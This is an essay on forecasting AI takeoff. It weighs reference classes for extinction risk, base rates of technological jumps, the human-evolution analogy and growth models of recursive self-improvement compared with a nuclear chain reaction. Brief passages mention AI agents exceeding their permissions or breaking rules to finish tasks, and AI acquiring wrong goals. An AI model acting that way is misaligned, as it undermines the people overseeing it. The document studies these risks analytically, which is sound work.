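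Estimates within a class can vary as much as estimates between classes. For defective products, the highest figure, the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, is nearly three billion times the lowest, an estimate of the chance of dying from recalled meat. For newly dominant species, the rate depends on which group is used. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the others caused no known extinctions, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Averaged over all 450 primate species, it is about 0.1%. Statistics has no rule for choosing between humans, great apes and primates as the right group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

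The estimate depends heavily on how past inventions are counted. Freitas-Groff got his lowest estimate by counting every past invention that could plausibly have seemed to threaten extinction. For a second estimate, he grouped the inventions into distinct categories. For a third, he took the share of threatening technologies among those emerging today and applied it to the past. His results correspond to about 81, 9 and 7 cases. None of these inventions caused extinction, so the formula above gives a 0.61%, 5% or 6.3% chance that the next one will.

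He thinks these figures are, if anything, too high, because the prior starts at 50% and ignores humanity's long survival. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* mentions the sceptical argument that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but concedes that this offers only mild comfort. Anyone who calculates that rate will find zero, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would be here to calculate it if humanity had died out. Records of machines don't have this problem, because people could survive a machine suddenly becoming autonomous and write about it.

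Freitas-Groff calls his work a rough, non-academic exercise and urges readers not to treat it as definitive. He chose some of the weights by intuition and gave the most weight to newly dominant species. He estimated the deaths that AI systems might cause by extrapolating from a handful of incidents, using statistical curves that did not fit the data. His averages therefore deserve less attention than his ranges.

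People who dislike such exercises call them "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new class. Yudkowsky's essay gives an example. A commenter called taw classed belief in a coming technological singularity with other beliefs in a new world, none of which had come true by taw's count. Hanson classed the singularity with farming and industry, after each of which the economy grew far faster, and projected that the next economy would double in size every one or two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. Those precedents suggest that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look ridiculous. The three classes lead to predictions of no change, very fast growth across the whole economy, and something entirely new.

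Freitas-Groff admits that there are many reference classes to choose from, but he argues that some are more plausible than others and that listing them shows what someone must assume to reach an extreme number. Among his classes, only the fate of large animals after humans arrived gives a chance of extinction well above 50%. The list is useful for locating a disagreement but can't settle it, because people who find the large-animal case most relevant will see no reason to average it with asteroids and recalled cars.

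### How often does technology jump?

Anyone who expects a sudden change in what AI can do, with or without a will, needs a base rate for jumps. To estimate one, AI Impacts searched 38 trends for large jumps, meaning those equal to a century or more of progress. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes these jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a long-range German gun from the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor from 1987. The jump for nuclear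 weapons was 7,000 years because chemical explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best chemical explosives.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs on a Swedish list rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. The list leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware, and AlphaZero, which its developers never released. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in the contest. Those results covered just two years, too short a period to establish much of a trend.

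The 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general, not the chance that AI will jump, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It also covers the whole recorded history of each trend, which in some cases is thousands of years. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% over ten years. The same study can therefore support "one in three" or "one in a hundred", depending on whether someone asks about all of history or the next decade. The yearly figure may be too low for a fast-moving field, because it averages over centuries in which little happened.

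A critic can also object that anyone can find or avoid a jump by choosing the right measure, and the data support this. In 1889 the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for those still standing. The first Atlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Land-speed records include no jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend if a single straight line represents past progress, but four if several lines do.

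Some famous inventions barely show up in the trend data. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. Counting small and doubtful jumps, measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Grace observes that the features that jump often matter less than overall performance. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was five times as heavy as any earlier ship and lost money for years.

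The best protection against this kind of cherry-picking is to choose a measure that fits the question before looking at the data. A chess rating is a poor measure of autonomy. It would be better to track the length of the tasks that agents complete without help, or how often they exceed their permissions.

Years of progress can also be a misleading unit when progress is fast. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every six months. A ten-year jump would then be 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million. If a new system raised that ability tenfold overnight, that would be only 20 months of progress, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity, though people who had to deal with the system might well call it sudden.

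Grace uses the transatlantic flight to explain how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as a record-breaking liner crossed the Atlantic in 1909. If it could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not cross the ocean until their range reached some 1,600 miles, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. When two airmen crossed in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

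A graph of Atlantic crossings shows a sudden jump, but anyone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen it coming. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. An unpowered missile has to leave at enormous speed to reach another continent, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. In these cases the outside view, based on past crossings, was a worse guide than the machines themselves. An AI agent that needs fifty correct steps in a row could cross a threshold in the same way.

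### When someone says that AI is different

In his 2010 essay, Yudkowsky mainly objects to people who cite the outside view to end a discussion. He quotes Hanson's warning that people will make excuses for why the next singularity is an exception. He replies that if every argument about how AI works counts as an excuse, nobody can correct a badly chosen reference class. Experiments showing that students should ignore their own plans when predicting when they will finish homework don't show that forecasters should ignore the workings of a machine unlike any in the record. He would rather reason about causes and make "weak, vague predictions".

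Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to stop the conversation. He thought inside and outside views differ by degree. An outside view relies on surface features that have proved useful in many settings, while an inside view relies on longer chains of reasoning about hidden features, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". He suggested asking how well such concepts have served other people who relied on them. That is a reasonable question, especially for Yudkowsky, who makes the strong, specific prediction in the same essay that a single AI project will rapidly pull away from everyone else by improving itself.

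*But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) makes the opposite complaint. For example, a sceptic points out that rulers have kept coerced populations under control for thousands of years, and a worried person answers that a superintelligent AI would be more capable and more alien than any population. AgentMa argues that this kind of answer is always available. Nobody has specified the future system, so people can suppose that it differs from any precedent in whatever way they need, and they assume that enough intelligence gets around any obstacle. No observation of today's systems can count against such a belief. AgentMa thinks this is why people who share the same facts put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%.

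The essay adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. This is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't favour the sceptics. An account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent points out, in a comment on the Substack version of *But AI is Different*, that putting AI in a class with past technologies is just as uncertain as taking it out. AgentMa also asserts that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record, which is a claim about a base rate, but the essay gives no count to support it.

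Both sides can protect their views from evidence. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character called Plato uses the outside view to defend a belief about souls. Whenever his opponent points out a relevant difference, Plato dismisses it as more special pleading from the inside view, so no difference can count against his belief.

Exempting a case from a base rate is sometimes clearly justified. A physicist who said in 1939 that a uranium bomb would be different from all earlier explosives was rejecting a thousand years of precedent, but physicists had measured the difference. A splitting uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, while a molecule of a chemical explosive releases a few dozen electronvolts at most. That measurement was a much better guide than the past trend in explosives. Vivek S makes a similar argument about jobs in a reply to AgentMa.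 Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but the comparison is unpersuasive because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so.

So anyone who exempts AI should name a difference that matters and say what evidence would count against it. Someone who holds that AI is unlike a loom because it is trained to finish tasks, for example, should expect agents with such training to break rules to finish tasks more often than comparable agents without it. If careful tests keep finding no difference, they should give up the exemption. A sceptic who puts AI in the same class as looms should likewise say how many rule-breaking agents it would take to move AI to a different class.

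## Does human evolution show that intelligence can leap?

People most often cite human evolution as the precedent for a leap in intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, an ape whose brain was probably about the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection has since changed the human brain rather modestly, yet people have built cities, reactors and spacecraft, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as stones for cracking nuts. The argument is that if a modest change to a brain had such an enormous effect, a modest change to an AI system may too.

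A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and about 86 billion neurons, a little over three times the chimpanzee's 400 cubic centimetres and 28 billion neurons. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, place the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees 6 million years ago, while *How Humans and Apes Are Different, and Why It Matters* dates the human split from the other African apes to between 7 and 10 million years ago. Nervous systems are at least 560 million years old, so the separate human branch covers only the last 1–2% of their history.

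Yudkowsky and Soares give a recent version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on their book's website. They write that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts and differ most visibly in size, and that humans have no special engineering module. They infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, a point at which a little more of the same thing makes a very large difference. In their view, because nobody knows which change took our ancestors over it, nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold. They compare people who want to wait for clearer signs to someone who watches early hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) making fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. That sign would come very late, since hominids took millions of years to get halfway and only two days to finish the trip.

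The joke makes a fair point about waiting too long, but distance from the earth is an odd measure of ability. A German rocket reached space in 1944, a satellite reached orbit in 1957 and a person followed in 1961, so anyone following rocketry had 25 years' notice of the 1969 moon landing. The jump appears only on a measure that stays near zero until the end, as with the first flight across the Atlantic.

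Brain size alone can't fully explain human intelligence, since African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the subject attributes most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, a much earlier hominid, to better "software", according to the outline in *New report*. AI models have also grown far more than brains did. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (essentially its weights) and that an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4, released four years later, at 1.8 trillion. That growth equals more than five successive enlargements, each as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved enormously over that period, but no single enlargement produced a leap like the one that brain growth seems to have produced in human evolution.

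Yudkowsky and Soares write that another three- or fourfold increase in size might be enough, or that AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research. Their uncertainty is honest, but it means that no number of enlargements without a leap would count as evidence against a threshold.

### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepts that the leap happened and explains it by what natural selection rewarded. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at inventing tools or passing on knowledge would have had few extra offspring, if any, so selection did little to develop those abilities. Simple changes that might have greatly improved them went unused until circumstances changed in one lineage. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements as they go along, and usefulness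 to rise fairly steadily.

Suppose a car maker's engineers have spent decades improving only comfort. When they turn to fuel consumption, they will find several easy ways to save fuel at once, and consumption will drop sharply. Engineers at a rival firm who worked on fuel consumption all along made those improvements years ago, one at a time.

Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose intelligence is either "jumpy", with large leaps built into it, or "smooth". Let p be the chance that a change in what selection rewards would produce a human-style leap even if intelligence is smooth. Then by the ordinary rules of probability:

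odds of "jumpy" after learning about humans ≤ odds before ÷ p

Someone who starts out 20% confident in "jumpy" has odds of 1 to 4. If p is 25%, the human case can raise that confidence to 50% at most. If p is 80%, it can raise it to about 24% at most. The human case is therefore weaker evidence for "jumpy" the more natural Christiano's explanation seems.

In their written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what this reply shows. Yudkowsky considered it an argument from ignorance, because the differences between evolution and engineering don't show that engineering will go smoothly. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the world, and he asked where to find the primate that drives a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person.

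His positive case is about brain design. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many in the time available. Yet brains that it had shaped for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people were good enough to build nuclear plants. He concludes that some small change to an ape's brain must improve performance in many fields at once.

This is good evidence that such a change exists close to the design of an ape's brain, but weaker evidence that one exists close to the design of a language model. Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim at generality directly. He also thought that the models of 2021 had gained a broad but shallow generality by training on huge amounts of data. Language models have since become far more useful, largely in the same way, so a system can evidently cover many fields without first making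 a leap like the one from apes to humans. Yudkowsky could still be right that deeper generality would arrive abruptly.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) challenges Christiano more specifically. He doubts that developers will pursue every simple improvement as soon as it is available. Much of the field gave up on neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on their limits. If researchers overlook an idea while computing power keeps getting cheaper, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone finally tries it. Developers also can't reward usefulness itself, only something they can measure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that other skills would follow. Training didn't directly reward those skills, much as evolution didn't directly select apes for engineering.

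In the comments on Ngo's essay, Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended Christiano with the example of a student who works at physics for years, then needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a leap, but only because the student hadn't been studying it. Shah preferred to ask only what a process selects for, and to avoid words such as "trying". Natural selection didn't select for culture or intelligence as such, but AI developers do select for intelligence.

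Ngo isolated the disagreement with a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys, selecting in every generation the ones that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys' descendants would get there more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody can run the experiment, and Ngo moved only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

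AI's usefulness will probably rise more smoothly than the human case suggests, for a reason Ngo mentions in a footnote. An animal has to do everything for itself, and one that can't find food dies no matter how well it does everything else. People can cover for whatever an AI system does badly, so a system with large gaps is already worth using. Autonomy may rise less smoothly, because a person has to stand by as long as an agent needs help with even one step.

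### The part that culture played

Human brains reached roughly their present size several hundred thousand years ago, long before farming began about 12,000 years ago. Hunter-gatherers had different brains from their ape ancestors, but the much more impressive advance from hunting and gathering to spaceflight involved very little biological change. People got to the moon because each generation could start from what earlier ones had learned.

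Experiments with young children support the same conclusion. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave a set of tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and physical causes, but the children were far better at learning from a demonstration. Very young children have had little time to benefit from culture, so the result suggests that people start out with a special talent for learning from others and a much smaller advantage in everything else.

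In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) therefore calls the comparison deceptive. He argues that the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". A species either has language and a culture that accumulates or it doesn't, and people already have both. This is a good argument against the claim that AI must end up as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. It is less convincing as an argument that no comparable step remains, because writing and printing each changed what people could do long after they had language.

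The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that leaves safety methods behind.) In a species without culture, an animal learns all its life, and then it dies and the learning is lost. The only thing that lasts is a slight change in the species' genes. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

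2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion adjustments per generation

Natural selection, by comparison, makes about one adjustment per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survived in their culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This figure is rough because the two kinds of adjustment are very different, but Pope's point would hold even if the figure were a thousand times too high. A vast amount of learning was being lost, and human progress sped up when language and teaching allowed people to preserve it.

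Pope argues that AI training has no such reserve. Developers put most of their computing power into one long run, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and discarding what each one finds out, and the model learns from text in which people have already stored their culture. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a large hidden reserve. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this. They write that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so neither has to be a threshold for AI as it may have been for hominids.

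One counter-reply is that culture may have had a threshold of its own. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and otherwise the skill is lost, then:

expected length of the chain = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

A skill passed on with 90% accuracy lasts for 10 links, with 95% for 20, and with 99% for 100. People who pass on skills slightly more accurately can therefore have a much richer culture, so the brain still matters even if culture gets credit. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. People might be able to pass on fishing reliably long before they can do the same for building houses, so the total number of skills in a culture could still grow gradually. Ngo agreed that his argument was inconclusive, but thought accuracy would matter more where one skill depends on another.

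Another counter-reply concerns what agents learn after training. An agent may spend hours working out how a company's software fits together, but its weights don't change, so most of what it learned helps no later agent unless somebody saves it, much as an animal's learning dies with the animal. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the lack of long-term memory and continuous learning is holding AI back, and that something may "click" once developers supply them. Pope's mechanism makes that suspicion more plausible. But agents lose much less of their learning than apes did, because they can already write notes, and developers can train new models on records of old sessions. Better memory might therefore bring a large gain, but one far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

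Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He names two ways it could happen, AI systems that speed up AI research and systems that collect their own training data, though he expects both to be less abrupt than the human case. He argues only that human evolution is no evidence for either. He compares it to a car company whose vehicles explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says that other car makers have almost nothing to learn from its accidents. His conclusion follows if he is right about what caused the human leap, but someone who is only 80% sure of that cause should still give human evolution a little weight.

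### Only a success could ask

Any species that can ask how intelligence evolves must descend from a lineage in which it did, so humans are not a randomly chosen case. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, every civilisation would still find that such intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

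Shulman and Bostrom were responding to Hans Moravec and David Chalmers, who argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. Because of the selection effect, one success doesn't tell us how hard the task was. Robin Hanson illustrates this with a puzzle in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one of the locks would normally take a million years, those who succeed will have spent only 12 to 18 minutes on it, on average, about the same as on a lock that would normally take ten hours.

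The effect weakens any inference from "a small change was enough for our ancestors" to "a change like that is easy to find", because the change may have been extremely lucky. The effect does not weaken the conclusion that such a brain is possible, or the evidence about how quickly culture grew once people had one.

It also leaves intact the evidence from animals that are not our ancestors, since we would be here to ask the question whether or not they were clever. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants each developed good memories and tool use separately from our own line. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal can't be extremely hard,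 unless evolution was lucky to produce that wormlike ancestor in the first place.

The evidence doesn't cover the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence. No other living animal has reached a human level, and Shulman, in a set of slides, lists a hard step there as one of the remaining possibilities. Timing limits how many such steps there could have been. When all the hard steps succeed, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, as with the locks. Earth is more than four billion years old, so two hard steps within the last six million years would be a remarkable coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that there was at most one in that period.

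How much the selection effect matters depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in some class, and the selection effect applies in full. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so under this assumption the selection effect matters very little. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that Moravec and Chalmers's argument survives under the second assumption and is moderately weakened under the first. Even if intelligence was easy to evolve, it could still have evolved slowly.

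### What the comparison supports

| Human lineage (source) | AI (target) | Does it help to explain the human leap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the brain grew three- to fourfold over millions of years | models grew about a thousandfold in four years | partly, though elephants have more neurons than people |
| selection favoured offspring, not technology | developers favour usefulness, but reward what they can measure | yes |
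| before language, most learning died with the learner | models start from the written record, but agents keep little of what they learn at work | yes |
| nobody could redesign a brain | AI systems can help to design their successors | no, it played no part |
| the ancestors already looked after themselves | a model does nothing until somebody runs it | no, the same is true of chimpanzees |
| abilities rose enormously | ? | the feature to infer |

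The second and third rows matter most, and people on both sides use them. Christiano sees what natural selection rewarded as a difference between evolution and AI development. Ngo suggests it may be a similarity, because developers can also miss what they don't measure. Vinding treats culture as a step that can't be repeated, while someone who stresses AI agents' poor memory can treat it as an example of a step AI could still take.

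Even how sudden the leap looks depends on how we measure time. The human branch, which is six million years old, takes up about the last 1% of the history of nervous systems. The same share of the seventy years since AI became a field is about eight months. But six million years is also 300,000 generations of 20 years each, and there is no known law for converting generations of apes into generations of AI models.

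So the human case gives no estimate of how fast a takeoff would be, or how likely a fast one is. It does show that a process can steadily improve what it rewards while something it doesn't reward increases rapidly. Applying this to AI would mean looking for abilities that developers neither train for nor test. Yudkowsky and Soares say their main argument doesn't depend on speed, because it requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people.

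The comparison is even weaker evidence about autonomy. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already found its own food and fled from predators, so the leap made an existing agent far more capable. Language models developed in the opposite order, acquiring broad knowledge before developers put them in a harness and gave them tasks. Human evolution never included an intelligent but passive brain, so it offers no precedent for such a brain starting to want things, but it can't rule that out either.

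People also use evolution to argue that AI may acquire the wrong goals. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. Pope replies that people learn what they want during their own lives, so someone who grows up in a modern city is like a new system trained in a new environment, not an old system that failed when moved there. This is a good objection to treating contraception as a model of how a trained AI would behave in unfamiliar surroundings, but rewarding a result still doesn't guarantee a creature that aims at it.

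## Is self-improving AI like a nuclear chain reaction?

AI systems already help to build their successors. If a better system does this work better, its successor may be better still, and so on. People who think this feedback loop could run away often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny adjustment can turn a barely warm pile of bricks into a working reactor. The physics is simple enough to show why the adjustment matters so much, so we can check whether AI research works the same way.

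### The pile in Chicago

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of them escape, some end up in nuclei that don't split, and some split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. Suppose 1,000 nuclei split and k is 0.99. They cause 990 more splits, those cause about 980, and within a thousand generations or so the chain dies out. If k is 1.01, the thousandth generation has about 21 million splits.

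A pile with k below 1 is not completely dead. Uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves, and each of these splits starts a short chain. Its average size is the sum of its generations:

splits per chain = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 10 splits when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. In each case the pile's activity rises and then levels off. When k reaches 1 the total has no limit, and above 1 the activity keeps growing until something reduces k.

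Chicago Pile-1, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942, was the first pile to get k above 1. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it contained about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide, and 45,000 blocks of graphite, which slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. The physicists measured the activity as they added each layer to work out how close k was to 1. On 2 December Fermi ordered a control rod, a plank covered with neutron-absorbing cadmium, pulled out another twelve inches. He predicted that the readings would now climb without levelling off, and they did, with k at about 1.0006. The activity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching some 16,000 times its starting level, before Fermi shut the pile down.

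Two minutes is a surprisingly long doubling time, since most neutrons in such a pile cause their next split within about a thousandth of a second. At that pace, with k at 1.0006, the activity would have doubled about every 1.2 seconds and risen 16,000-fold in about 16 seconds. It grew more slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons come out only when the fragments of a split nucleus decay, often many seconds later. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been about 0.994, so the prompt neutrons, which come out at once, could not keep the chain going by themselves. The growth therefore depended on the delayed neutrons, and their delay gave people time to push a control rod back in.

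k only has to pass about 1.0065 for the prompt neutrons alone to make the reaction grow, and activity can then double in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reactor explodes at this point, and the American test reactor SL-1 destroyed itself this way in 1961. But some research reactors pass this point on purpose and survive, because k drops sharply as their fuel heats up. The outcome past the threshold therefore depends on whether the growth itself raises or lowers k.

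### Good's argument, and the pile as an analogy

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

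Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first such machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, which designs one that is 5 points better, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink so quickly, and the ability to design better machines doesn't guarantee that. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) names "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning how much further improvement a system gets from investing its improvements in more research.

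Yudkowsky had already used the Chicago pile in his essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* to show that a loop repeating the same step can cause sudden change, despite its regularity. His later account with Soares adds that men waiting for their draft papers stacked the bricks inside a major city, with no containment building, and that nothing went wrong because Fermi understood the process before he started it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI developers are nowhere near that level of understanding, but they concede that Fermi could have been mistaken. The designers of a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 wrongly thought that one form of lithium in it would be inert, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they expected.

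They imagine a sceptic who says that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit, and reply that the limit need not be low. This is correct, but it leaves open where the limit on AI research lies and whether the process has a threshold at all. The idea of a loop now has wide support among researchers, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) traces many leading researchers' expectations of enormous change to it. To find out whether the loop behaves like the pile, someone has to describe it as carefully as Fermi's team described theirs.

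### A model of the loop

Let A be software capability, meaning how much a given set of chips can achieve. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computing power. An established model from the economics of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues use as their starting point for AI, describes its growth like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, and R is research effort. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If effort stays constant, A grows by the same percentage every year when β is 0. When β is 1, it grows by the same amount every year, so the percentage shrinks as A rises.

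As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Once AI systems do it, better software amounts to more or better researchers on the same chips. The simplest assumption is that R is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate is then:

(dA/dt) ÷ A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, with the threshold at r = 1. Each doubling of A divides the time to the next one by 2^(λ−β). The table gives examples in which β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

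| λ | r | First doubling | Second | Third | A after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | about 180 times the start |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 16 times |

The loop also has a threshold, but crossing it changes the loop's behavior much more gradually than it changes a pile's. A pile's activity levels off almost at once with k at 0.8, while software with r at 0.8 still improves sixteenfold in five years. With r at 1.2, the second doubling takes only about seven weeks less than the first, and it takes about seven years for progress to become ten times as fast as at the start.

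The ratio r alone doesn't determine the pace. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 again, but the second doubling takes 11.2 months rather than 10.4, because the difference between λ and β is smaller.

### Chips, waiting times and stubborn tasks

The model leaves out several things that could weaken the loop. One is that researchers need chips to try out their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Suppose that research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power:

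R = √(labour × computing power)

If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the labour now raises R by only 41%. Growth accelerates only if r is above 2, so it would slow down in all three rows of the table. If labour and chips are needed in a fixed ratio, extra labour is useless once all the chips are in use. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well one can replace the other. Cunningham's paper, which they co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

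Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think there are ways around the shortage. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. If useful computing power also rises in proportion to A, then R does too, and the threshold goes back to 1. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones, so developers with a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent methods that they can't use. Developers may also have found methods for large runs because they were planning large runs.

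Experiments also take time, but in the equation every improvement speeds up research immediately. Taken literally, the case where λ is 1.2 reaches infinite capability after about 93 months, because each doubling takes less time than the last. The fifty-first doubling would take less than nine hours, but Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training a model from scratch takes months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time needed to go once around the loop its generation time. It shows that growth can't become infinite by any date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can be faster than exponential. If software became twice as good in one year, four times as good in the next and eight times as good in the third, it would be 64 times as good after three years. If that pattern continued, it would be about 33,000 times as good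 after five years, but never infinitely good. The difference between this and infinite growth might not matter much to people living through it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a model with a reproduction number similar to k. This number compares how much a small gain in research ability adds to later productivity with how much harder further progress has become. When it is above 1, small gains amplify. Adding researchers speeds this up only until the delay becomes the limit. After that, a gain can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, that means at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however many AI researchers a company runs.

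Training runs and slow experiments therefore slow the loop, much as delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction. The comparison also suggests that the loop could run much faster if improvements that don't need a new training run, such as a better harness, were enough to sustain it by themselves. Eth and Davidson also point out that more efficient algorithms could gradually shorten the training runs.

The third omission is that some tasks may resist automation. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the remaining tasks take as long as before, then:

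greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

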